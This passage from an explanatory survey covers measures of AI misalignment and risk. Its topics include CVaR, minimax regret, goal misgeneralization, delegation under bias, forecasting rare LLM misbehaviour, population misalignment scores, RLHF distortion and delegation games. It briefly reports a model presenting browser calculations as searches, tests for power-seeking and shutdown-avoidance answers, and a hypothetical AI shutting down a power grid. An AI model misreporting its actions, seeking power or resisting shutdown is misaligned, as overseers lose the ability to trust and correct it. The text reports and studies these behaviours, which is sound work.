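| Average over the worst 1% of orders | 80 | 8,000 |

*Worst-case loss* is the largest loss that has any chance of occurring. A *threshold probability* is the chance that L exceeds a chosen limit. The choice of limit can reverse the ranking, because the reckless AI looks worse with a limit of 1,000 and much better with a limit of 50. With a limit of 1,000, a threshold probability also treats a loss of 1,001 the same as a loss of 80,000.

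Normalized regret makes both faults look small because it divides the loss by the gap between the best and worst attainable values. If that gap is 80,000, both AIs score 80/80,000 = 0.001, even though the wasteful one loses 80 on every order.

### Averaging over the worst cases

Banks and insurers often use *value at risk*, the smallest amount that losses exceed with a probability of at most α. The reckless AI loses anything on only 0.1% of orders, so its value at risk at α = 1% is 0, the same as a perfect AI's. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) points out that value at risk doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it.

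*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev in 2000, that works for any distribution of losses:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_t\left\{t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

For the reckless AI at α = 1%, the best choice is t = 0, which gives 80/0.01 = 8,000. Counting gives the same result, since the worst 1% of 1,000 orders is ten orders, of which one loses 80,000 and nine lose nothing. A simpler definition takes the average of all losses at or above the value at risk, but it can fail when the distribution jumps, as it does here. The value at risk is 0 and every loss is at least 0, so this definition would average over all the orders and give 80.

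At α = 100%, CVaR equals the expected loss. The reckless AI's CVaR rises to 800 at α = 10%, 8,000 at 1% and 80,000 at 0.1%, while the wasteful AI's stays at 80.

Another advantage of CVaR over value at risk is that a group's CVaR is never more than the sum of its members' CVaRs. Value at risk lacks this property. Suppose eleven hospitals each place one order through a separate copy of the reckless AI, and the copies fail independently. Each hospital's value at risk at the 1% level is 0. But the chance that at least one of the eleven orders fails is 1.09%, so the group's value at risk is 80,000.

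### Regret in the worst situation

Worst-case loss is not very informative for an agent that has some tiny chance of doing almost anything. An AI that orders the wrong strength of a medicine once in 1,000 times and one that does so once in a trillion times both have a worst-case loss of 80,000. The human staff have the same worst-case loss, because they can also misread a label. The hospital can't refuse every policy that might kill a patient, because both ordering medicines and not ordering them carry that risk.

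*Minimax regret*, a criterion that the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, takes the worst case over situations but still averages over chance events within each one. It calculates each policy's regret in every situation θ and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_\theta\Big[\max_{\pi'}V_P(\pi';\theta)-V_P(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

In the example where the regulator will recall one of two brands of antibiotic, buying half of each has a regret of 60 whichever brand is recalled. Buying only one brand risks a regret of 200. Minimax regret therefore favors buying half of each, and the hospital can apply it without knowing how likely each recall is.

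Using regret also avoids a problem with comparing policies by their lowest value. Suppose a transport strike would stop all deliveries and make every policy worth −150, its lowest value in any situation. Comparing lowest values then can't separate good ordering from bad. All policies have zero regret during the strike, so minimax regret depends only on the other situations.

However, minimax regret depends heavily on which situations are on the list. Suppose a manager adds the possibility that saboteurs have poisoned the country's entire supply of antibiotics, so that buying any normal quantity would lose 10,000. Ordering none has a regret of 100 if the regulator recalls one brand and 0 if there are saboteurs. Under minimax regret, ordering none now beats buying half of each, even if sabotage is so unlikely that expected loss would give it almost no weight.

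### Training against the worst situation

Minimax regret can also serve as a training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal there. In one of its simulated worlds, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner behaves almost exactly like one that has learned to go to the cheese.

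Suppose finding the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is in the corner in all but one of 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible may produce this mouse. If the cheese is later somewhere else in every maze, the mouse may lose nearly everything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of training mazes with the cheese away from the corner is no larger than the margin at which training stops.

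Training for minimax regret adds an adversary that picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest. An ideal agent can see each maze and act optimally in it, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within 0.01 of that optimum has regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes it meets later.

The researchers tested this in three grid worlds, varying the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training taught the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. The strongest regret-based method taught the right goal at every nonzero share they tested.

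That method could calculate the best possible score on each level exactly, which is rarely feasible. When it had to use the highest score the agent had achieved instead, it did worse than ordinary training in a world where the agent collects keys to open chests. Chests were scarce on the revealing levels, so the agent seldom got a high score by luck. The method therefore underestimated both the best possible score and the regret.

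The guarantee also requires the reward to be correct in the rare situations that the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may specify it incorrectly in those situations. For example, an adversary can't reveal that low spending is the wrong goal if the reward measures only spending.

### Delegating without probabilities

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how a principal's worst-case regret depends on the agent's bias. Only the agent observes θ, a number between 0 and 1. The principal wants the action a to equal θ, but the agent wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the agent's bias. The principal's regret is (a − θ)². For example, the pharmacy AI might know how much of a drug the wards need and always want to order b more than that.

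The hospital doesn't know how likely each value of θ is, and it can't pay the AI to act as the hospital wants, but it can restrict the AI's options. With a fixed set of options, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is the smaller of b² and 1/4. If the bias b is at most 1/2, the hospital should let the AI choose freely and accept a regret of up to b². If the bias is larger, the hospital should ignore the AI and always order 1/2, which is never wrong by more than 1/2, so the regret is at most 1/4.

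Choosing the restriction by lottery lowers worst-case regret. Suppose b = 1/2. With probability 1/3 the hospital orders 1/4 regardless of what the AI wants, and with probability 2/3 it lets the AI order anything from 1/2 to 1. The first rule limits overordering when the wards need little, and the second allows larger orders when they need a lot. Averaged over the lottery, regret is at most 3/16 for any θ, down from 1/4.

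He and colleagues prove that the best lottery achieves a worst-case regret of

$$b^2\left(1-\tfrac12 e^{\,1-1/b}\right)^2$$

| Bias b | Worst-case regret, best fixed rule | Worst-case regret, best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0594 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.166 |
| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.232 |

Doubling a small bias roughly quadruples worst-case regret. When the bias is already large, more misalignment does the hospital little extra harm, because the hospital gives the AI's preferences little weight.

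The best lottery always offers one default order and never allows the orders just above it. At b = 1/2, the default is about 0.41, and the next order the AI might be allowed to place is about 0.59. This gap is large enough that an AI only slightly tempted to overorder stays at the default. The default and the gap both grow with the bias, and the rule remains optimal even if the hospital knows only an upper limit on b.

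The guarantee covers the average over the lottery, not each draw. In the simple lottery with b = 1/2, the hospital might draw the fixed order of 1/4 in a week when the wards need 1, which gives a regret of 9/16. A hospital that cared most about its worst week would do better with a fixed order of 1/2.

### Do the stakes belong in the utility function?

Someone who accepts expected utility theory can argue that none of these alternatives is necessary. The argument has three premises:

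- The hospital's utilities are correct. A loss of 80,000 is then exactly bad enough that the hospital doesn't mind whether it loses 80 for certain or takes a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 80,000.
- The probability of 0.001 is correct.
- A rational principal ranks policies by expected utility.

The two AIs are therefore equally bad. If the hospital still prefers the wasteful one, it must think poisoning a patient is worse than a loss of 80,000, and it should correct that number. Penalizing the tail separately would count the same harm twice.

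Some philosophers reject the third premise, but replacing expected loss with CVaR can favor an AI that loses far more on average. An AI that loses 7,000 on every order has a CVaR of 7,000 at the 1% level, so it ranks as better than the reckless AI, whose CVaR is 8,000. Over 1,000 orders, it would lose 7 million, while the reckless AI would lose 80,000 on average.

The better argument for tail measures is that the first two premises may be wrong. The hospital sees the cost of waste on every order, so it can soon correct the figure of 80. But it may never have had the accident that the 80,000 represents. If the correct figure is 800,000, the reckless AI's expected loss is 800. If 80,000 is correct but the accident happens once in 200 orders, the expected loss is 400.

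These reasons to distrust the reckless AI's 80 apply equally to its CVaR of 8,000, which is the 80 divided by 0.01. As long as failures are rarer than 1%, an error in either input changes both results by the same factor. Worst-case loss and minimax regret depend on the 80,000 but not on the probability. To use a threshold probability, the hospital only has to judge that the accident is worse than the limit, which it can do with more confidence, but it must still estimate how often accidents happen.

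### When the tail dominates the average

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can dominate an expected-utility calculation. Suppose future changes in consumption follow a bell curve. If we know its width, very large disasters are so improbable that the calculation works. But we have to estimate the width from a finite number of observations, and the true curve may be wider than our estimate.

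Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a heavy-tailed, or *fat-tailed*, distribution, where the probability of a disaster falls only as a power of its size. In Weitzman's model, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with the size of the disaster (measured by the fall in the logarithm of consumption). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of that extra unit is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected value stays infinite for any finite number of them. Weitzman calls the general result the *dismal theorem*.

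Assuming a limit to how bad things can get removes the infinity. Weitzman does this with a floor on consumption that depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of death. The floor is about 1% of today's consumption if they value a life at about 100 times annual consumption per person, and about 0.1% if they value it at 1,000 times. But the answer can then depend heavily on a number that nobody knows well.

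Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs unusually strong assumptions, including that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a utility function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. A fat tail is also not enough, because the expected loss is still finite if probabilities fall fast enough relative to the growth in harm.

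Nordhaus suggests extending the calculation to rarer and rarer events to see whether the total approaches a limit. Suppose failures that occur once in 1,000 orders contribute 80 to an AI's expected loss. If failures become five times as bad each time they become ten times rarer, the contributions are 80, 40, 20 and so on, and the total approaches 160. If they become twenty times as bad, the contributions are 80, 160, 320 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Nordhaus calls the second case *strong tail dominance*. He concluded that nobody had yet found a real example, although tail events can be extremely important even without strong tail dominance.

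He also points out that the theorem doesn't compare policies. This matters because value loss is always a comparison between policies. If an asteroid would destroy the hospital whichever AI the hospital used, the disaster is irrelevant to the choice between AIs.

### What a clean test record shows

Even if the hospital knows how bad a failure would be, it still has to estimate how often one will happen. An AI that fails on each order with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n orders without a failure. The reckless AI would pass a test of 100 orders 90% of the time and a test of 1,000 orders 37% of the time.

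After 10,000 orders without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 0.0003, because any higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. If each failure costs 80,000, the expected loss could still be as high as 24 per order. Lowering that bound to 1 per order would take about 240,000 orders without a failure. If nobody knows how bad a failure could be, the expected loss can't be bounded this way, however many orders pass without one.

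Developers can run much larger tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations and has a new model write the next reply. The study used about 1.3 million conversations and predicted how often various kinds of misbehavior would occur after release. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. But the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a behavior at that rate would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages.

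Some errors were much larger. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, their predictions for this model were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

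### Making rare failures easier to measure

Testing only one answer to each question can also make a model look safer than it is, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

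To avoid collecting so many answers, they used *importance sampling*. They made a deliberately unsafe version of each model, sampled its answers and corrected for how much more often it produced them:

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here k is the number of answers, p and q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to answer $x_i$, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe model is 2,000 times as likely to write a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But harmless rewording of a request sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be of little use in predicting the probability for another.

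*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model's behavior exceeds a given limit, without access to the model's internals. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe behavior, generates variations on them and repeats. If there are three successively higher limits and a tenth of the prompts at each stage pass, the probability of passing all three is 0.1³ = 0.001. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for extremely long responses, and also tested the open models for repetitive ones. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the results vary substantially with it. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the probabilities as a way to compare models under controlled conditions,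 not as predictions of how often users will see these failures.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model will misbehave, even if it never has. To extrapolate to larger numbers of queries, they assume that for the riskiest queries, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

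Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has −ln p = 10, where p is the probability of misbehavior, and the riskiest in 1,000 has −ln p = 7. The tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 0.7. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 3.43. The probability of misbehavior on the riskiest query would then rise from 0.0009 in a test of 1,000 queries to 0.03 in use with 100,000.

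Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in tests of 100 to 1,000, then forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. They tested Claude models released in 2024, and their base versions, with queries for dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts that instead assumed a bell curve for all the risk scores were too low 72% of the time. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, although a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do.

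The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Even if they do, a small test may miss a rare kind of query that is much more dangerous than the rest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

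They propose changing the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the worst case in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In a grid world with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14.

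A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore allow only changes that would lower a risk score. In a run without this safeguard and with a fixed division of prompts, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

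## Misalignment in a population across weighted issues

Regret compares an agent's policy with what one principal wants, but the pharmacy AI serves a finance office, nurses and patients who want different things. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Aidan Kierans, Avijit Ghosh, Hananel Hazan and Shiri Dori-Hacohen instead treat misalignment as a property of a whole population, which can include people, AI systems or both. No member of the population is treated as the principal.

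### Drawing two agents at random

The model sorts disagreements into *problem areas*, such as which supplier to use or when to take deliveries. An agent has at most one goal in each area. Every pair of goals has a *conflict* value c between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the two are incompatible. Two agents never conflict if they share a goal or if either has none. The population's misalignment in an area is the probability that two different agents drawn at random have incompatible goals.

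Suppose a hospital's purchasing committee has ten members. Six want to buy only from North and four only from South, so the two goals are in full conflict. Of the 45 possible pairs of members, 6 × 4 = 24 disagree, so the score is 24/45 = 0.533.

Members may not care equally about the choice. Each agent i therefore has a weight $w_p^i$ between 0 and 1 for each area p, and each pair counts in proportion to the geometric mean of its two weights. For n agents and m areas, the overall score is

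$$M=\frac1m\sum_{p=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}c\big(g_p^i,g_p^j\big)\sqrt{w_p^i\,w_p^j}$$

where $g_p^i$ is agent i's goal in area p. If the six have a weight of 1 and the four a weight of 0.25, each disagreeing pair counts as √0.25 = 0.5, and the score falls to 0.267. If the committee also has to pick a delivery day and everyone wants Tuesday, the second area scores 0 and the average over both areas is 0.133.

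Kierans and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it lowers the score when one agent cares a lot about an issue and the other hardly cares at all. An arithmetic mean would count each disagreeing pair as 0.625.

### A measure of public controversy

The model adapts earlier work on controversy among people. In *Modeling Controversy within Populations* (2017), Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan define the *contention* of a topic as the probability that two randomly chosen people hold conflicting stances on it. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (2017), the same researchers argue that contention depends on the population, so a topic can divide the public without dividing scientists. Most earlier work in computer science had treated controversy as a fixed property of the topic.

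Contention alone is a poor measure of how much a dispute matters. In 2015 a photograph of a dress spread around the world because people couldn't agree whether it was blue and black or white and gold. On a scale where an even split scores 1, a poll about the dress had a contention of 0.88, compared with 1.00 for Britain's vote on leaving the European Union. Jang and colleagues therefore measure importance separately, as the share of the population that the topic affects. They multiplied contention by importance to track controversies on Twitter.

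Kierans and colleagues use weights to include importance in the score. This is convenient, but a low score can mean either that few agents disagree or that many disagree about something they don't care about.

### What the simulations found

Kierans and colleagues explored the formula by simulating populations of up to 1,000 agents. When agents picked at random among k mutually exclusive goals and cared fully about them, the score settled near (k − 1)/k as the population grew, which is 1/2 for two goals and 4/5 for five. Adding more areas of the same kind did not change the score, because it is an average over areas.

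The score was highest when agents split evenly among the goals. With two goals and 1,000 agents, an even split scores 0.50 and a split of 900 to 100 scores 0.18.

Another simulation reduced the weight that one group attached to its goal. Kierans and colleagues report that a weight of zero effectively eliminates misalignment in that area, but this is true only when there are two goals. With four equally common goals, the other three groups still conflict with one another, and the score falls from 0.75 to about 0.375.

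They also varied the level of conflict, and populations with the same average level ended up with similar scores, however the conflict was spread over the issues. Mild disagreement about everything can therefore score about the same as total conflict over half the issues and agreement on the rest.

These results all follow from the formula, so the simulations show how the score behaves but can't show that a population with a higher score suffers more harm.

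### A shop and a car

The first case study has three agents: a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. When the customer buys groceries, she wants convenience at a low price, and the system saves her time by suggesting familiar items. Late at night, it leads her to buy holiday decorations on clearance, which she regrets and returns. In household shopping, her goal is to avoid impulse purchases, the retailer's is to sell inventory, and the recommender's is to maximize the value of each checkout.

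| Pair | Conflict over food | Conflict over household items | Household conflict after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Averaging the last column gives a household score of 0.42. The score for food is 0.09, and the overall score is 0.26. Kierans and colleagues note that the lower food score fits the intuition that the three are better aligned over food. However, they chose the conflict values and weights themselves, so this fit is weak evidence for the model.

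The second case, from the CARLA driving simulator, involves a self-driving car that unexpectedly meets a pedestrian. The eight problem areas are events that the simulator's driving challenge penalizes, including collisions, running a red light and blocking the route. The car's weights, based on those penalties, are 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.2 to 0.4 for everything else. The pedestrian's weights are estimated at 0.99 for that collision and 0.15 or less for the rest.

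In a simulated population of 1,000 cars and pedestrians, the score stayed low for almost every mixture of the two, even with full conflict in all eight areas. The published weights give an even mixture a score of about 0.11, compared with 0.50 if every weight were 1. For one car and one pedestrian, the score is 0.70 for the collision alone but 0.21 over all eight areas. The second score is lower because it averages the collision, where the pedestrian's life is at stake, with seven traffic matters she barely cares about.

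The conflict itself is also an assumption. Both agents want to avoid all eight events, and under the model's rule, agents with the same goal don't conflict. Kierans and colleagues suppose that the two might disagree about how to avoid a collision, but representing that properly would require more specific goals, such as "the car brakes" and "the car swerves".

### One dangerous agent among a thousand

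Suppose 999 people want the power grid to keep running and one AI wants to shut it down. Only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs conflict, so the misalignment score is 0.002, even if the AI is able to shut the grid down. If a thousand people split evenly over the color of a dress and all give the issue full weight, the score is 0.50.

Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out power relations between agents. They mention the option of giving some agents more weight than others, but advise against it because they want the model to help align AI fairly. Even with that change, the formula would have no term for how much harm an agent can do.

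The same problem affects the shop. Kierans and colleagues say it is easy to add more agents of any type and recalculate. With 1,000 identical customers instead of one, the household score drops from 0.42 to 0.002, even though the recommender treats each customer exactly as before. The score drops because nearly every pair now consists of two customers who agree.

The model also misses the harm an indifferent agent can do. An agent that gives an issue zero weight is treated as having no goal on it, and so as conflicting with nobody over it. A pharmacy AI that cares only about spending would therefore add nothing to the hospital's misalignment score for patient care. But in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete objectives, an agent drives the things it ignores to their lowest possible level.

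### Who draws the boundaries?

The committee's overall score was 0.133, with one disputed area and one where everyone agreed. If someone divides the dispute about bandages into separate disputes about gauze, tape and plasters, with the same members on each side, the score rises to (3 × 0.267 + 0)/4 = 0.2, even though nobody has changed their mind. Someone who wanted a lower score could add areas where everybody agrees.

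The model sometimes requires such splitting because it allows each agent only one goal per area. For a person torn over whether to eat a cookie, Kierans and colleagues suggest treating "consuming sugar" and "having the experience of eating a cookie" as separate areas. They concede that how to define problem areas precisely is still an open question.

The number of agents matters too. Kierans and colleagues give (k − 1)/k as the upper limit for k goals, but this holds only for very large populations. Two agents with opposite goals score 1, not 1/2, because the only possible pair conflicts. For n agents divided evenly among k goals, the correct maximum, which the paper also derives, is

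$$\frac{n(k-1)}{k(n-1)}$$

The discrepancy comes from a change in the sampling. Jang and colleagues and the 2023 workshop version of *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* allow the same individual to be drawn twice, which makes the limit of (k − 1)/k exact. The later version requires two different agents but keeps the old limit. Under the later sampling, three agents with three goals can score as high as 1, so the shopping result of 0.42 is less than half of the maximum rather than nearly two-thirds of it.

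Jang and colleagues also divide each score by its limit, so an even split scores 1 regardless of the number of stances. This makes it easier to compare an area with two goals to one with five.

### Where the score is useful

For a fixed population and list of areas, the score can show where people disagree most. It doesn't require anyone's full utility function or any record of the AI's behavior. A staff survey might show that nurses and the finance office agree about stock records but clash over expensive drugs, and the hospital could then give the drug budget more attention. Two agents may also be allies in one area and opponents in another, which a single distance between their utility functions would not show.

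The separate scores are more useful than the average. In the shop, the conflict between customer and recommender accounts for 55% of the misalignment over household items, which suggests changing the recommender's goal first. A reader couldn't tell this from the overall figure of 0.26. No version of the score measures what the agents would lose by acting on their disagreements, which depends on how they interact.

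### Distortion: what a system delivers to people who disagree

Developers often train a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well the result can serve a population with mixed tastes. They define a training method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio

$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\text{highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the policy that the method learns}}$$

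A distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the average utility it could have had. Distortion is similar to regret, but uses the population's average utility instead of the principal's utility.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that someone choosing between x and y picks x with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, and β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 4.6, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time.

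Such choices don't reveal enough about how strongly people feel. Suppose a hospital must choose one lunch menu for everybody, and each patient compares two menus. Because of an allergy, 18.7% of patients can eat only one special menu, which is worth 1 to them, and every other menu is worth 0. The remaining patients get 0.1 from any ordinary menu and 0 from the special one. At β = 4.6, the allergic patients choose the special menu over an ordinary one 99% of the time, and the remaining patients do so 38.7% of the time. Overall, the special menu wins half its comparisons, and so does every ordinary menu.

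The special menu has an average utility of 0.187, and each ordinary menu 0.081. But the comparison results are indistinguishable from coin tosses, so a method that uses only those results can't identify the special menu. If there are a hundred ordinary menus, it will almost certainly choose one of them, and patients will get less than half the average utility that the special menu would have given them.

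Gölz and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that, with one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac\beta2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.35 at β = 4.6. More patients don't help, because the limit holds even with infinitely many comparisons.

If we weight the two groups 1 and 0.1, the population score for the same hospital is about 0.10, whichever menu it serves. Distortion depends on which menu the hospital chooses, so it is the better measure for judging a training method.

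### Which methods reach the limit?

*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat, on average, in people's comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion exactly matches the lower limit. This remains true if the policy must stay within a given KL divergence of an original model, as long as the best achievable utility is subject to the same restriction.

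The more common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), fits a single reward function to everyone's comparisons and then optimizes it. Without a KL restriction, its distortion at β = 4.6 is above the limit of about 2.35 but at most 5.5. The distortion can grow exponentially with β when the restriction is added.

In an example with β = 10, nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from answer c, 0.1 from answer a and 0 from answer b, but two people in 10,000 get 1 from b and 0 from the others. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because those few people prefer it. If people hardly ever compare a with b, RLHF gives b the higher reward. This does no harm if the chatbot can answer c. But if it has to stay close to an original model that almost never gives c, it will choose b, whose average utility is 0.0002, over a, whose average utility is 0.1.

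Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this failure to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model gives. They study a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. When the two sets of answers have the same distribution, this method's distortion grows only in proportion to β, the same rate as the best possible method. A developer can aim for matching distributions by having people compare answers sampled from the original model.

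Asking each person for more than one comparison could also help. In the menu example, the special menu would win both of a patient's comparisons about 31% of the time, while an ordinary menu would win two comparisons with other ordinary menus 25% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population. But RLHF and Nash learning don't use the fact that two answers came from the same person, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit of about 2.35 still applies to both methods.

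### Serving different groups differently

A hospital that knows who has the allergy can serve each group its favorite lunch, which raises average utility from 0.187 with the best single menu to 0.268. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for learning a policy when people belong to several overlapping groups. With enough comparisons, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning provides for the population as a whole. If a group's members share a favorite that the policy is free to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1.

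A test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. It measured distortion separately for six groups, including everyone together and groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise.

| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 |
| Coffee chosen at random | 1.12 |
| Groupwise method | 1.08 |

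Nash learning raised the population's average utility above that of random choice but left several groups worse off. Its distortion was still far below the theoretical worst case, which is infinite here because the simulated choices followed the ratings exactly. The distortion was limited partly by the test itself, which kept every policy, including the best one for each group, fairly close to random choice.

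Distortion also depends on where we set the zero of the utility scale. If we add 0.5 to every patient's utility for every menu, the averages become 0.687 and 0.581, and their ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.18. The difference between the averages is still 0.106, and no patient's preferences have changed. Averaging also assumes that a utility of 1 means the same for every patient, and comparisons can't establish this, however many we collect.

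## Several agents acting for several principals

Sourbut and colleagues study *delegation games* to work out how much agents' disagreements harm the people they act for. In these games, each principal hands every decision to its own agent, and each agent's choices affect the others. Every outcome therefore has two sets of payoffs, one given by the agents' utility functions and one by the principals'.

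*Welfare* means average utility. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of policies in which no agent can increase its own utility by changing only its own policy. Capable agents that pursue their own objectives without cooperating can get stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for all of them.

### Two cars and two routes

In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront 2, but congestion reduces this value by 3 if both cars choose the autobahn and by 2 if both choose the beachfront.

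| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Cars' average | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Suppose the passengers want exactly what their cars want, so that only the cars' payoffs matter. Each car gets a higher payoff by taking the autobahn, whatever the other car does. Both take it, and their average payoff is 3. The *maximal welfare*, the highest average payoff of any outcome, is 4. The passengers therefore lose 1 on average, although each car serves its own passenger faithfully and makes no mistakes.

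The *ideal welfare* is 6, the average if both cars could have their favorite outcome at once. This is impossible because only one car can have the autobahn to itself.

With the passengers' real payoffs, the first passenger prefers the beachfront, and the best outcome is worth 5 on average. If both cars take the autobahn, the passengers get 2.5, so their *welfare regret* is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A wrong goal and a failure to cooperate both contribute to this regret.

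### Measuring control

Two of the four measures describe how well each principal controls its agent. They separate the agent's goal from its skill, much as one can split a single agent's regret.

*Individual alignment* compares the utility functions of principal i and its agent, $\hat u_i$ and $u_i$. Like STARC, the measure first standardizes both functions:

$$\nu(u_i)=\frac{u_i-c_i}{m_i},\qquad \mathrm{IA}_i=1-\tfrac12\big\lVert\nu(\hat u_i)-\nu(u_i)\big\rVert$$

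In Sourbut and colleagues' experiments, $c_i$ is the average utility over all outcomes and $m_i$ is the length of what remains after subtracting it. A score of 1 means identical preferences and 0 means exactly opposite ones. By this calculation, the first car scores 0.24 and the second 0.90.

If we measured the distance between the two utility functions only by their largest gap, the utilities (−1, 0, 1) would be as far from (1, 1, −1) as from their exact opposite, (1, 0, −1). Sourbut and colleagues therefore require a distance that reaches its maximum only for exact opposites.

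*Individual capability* is the share of its attainable utility that an agent secures, given what the others do:

$$\mathrm{IC}_i=\frac{u_i(\sigma)-\min_{\sigma_i'}u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})}{\max_{\sigma_i'}u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-\min_{\sigma_i'}u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})}$$

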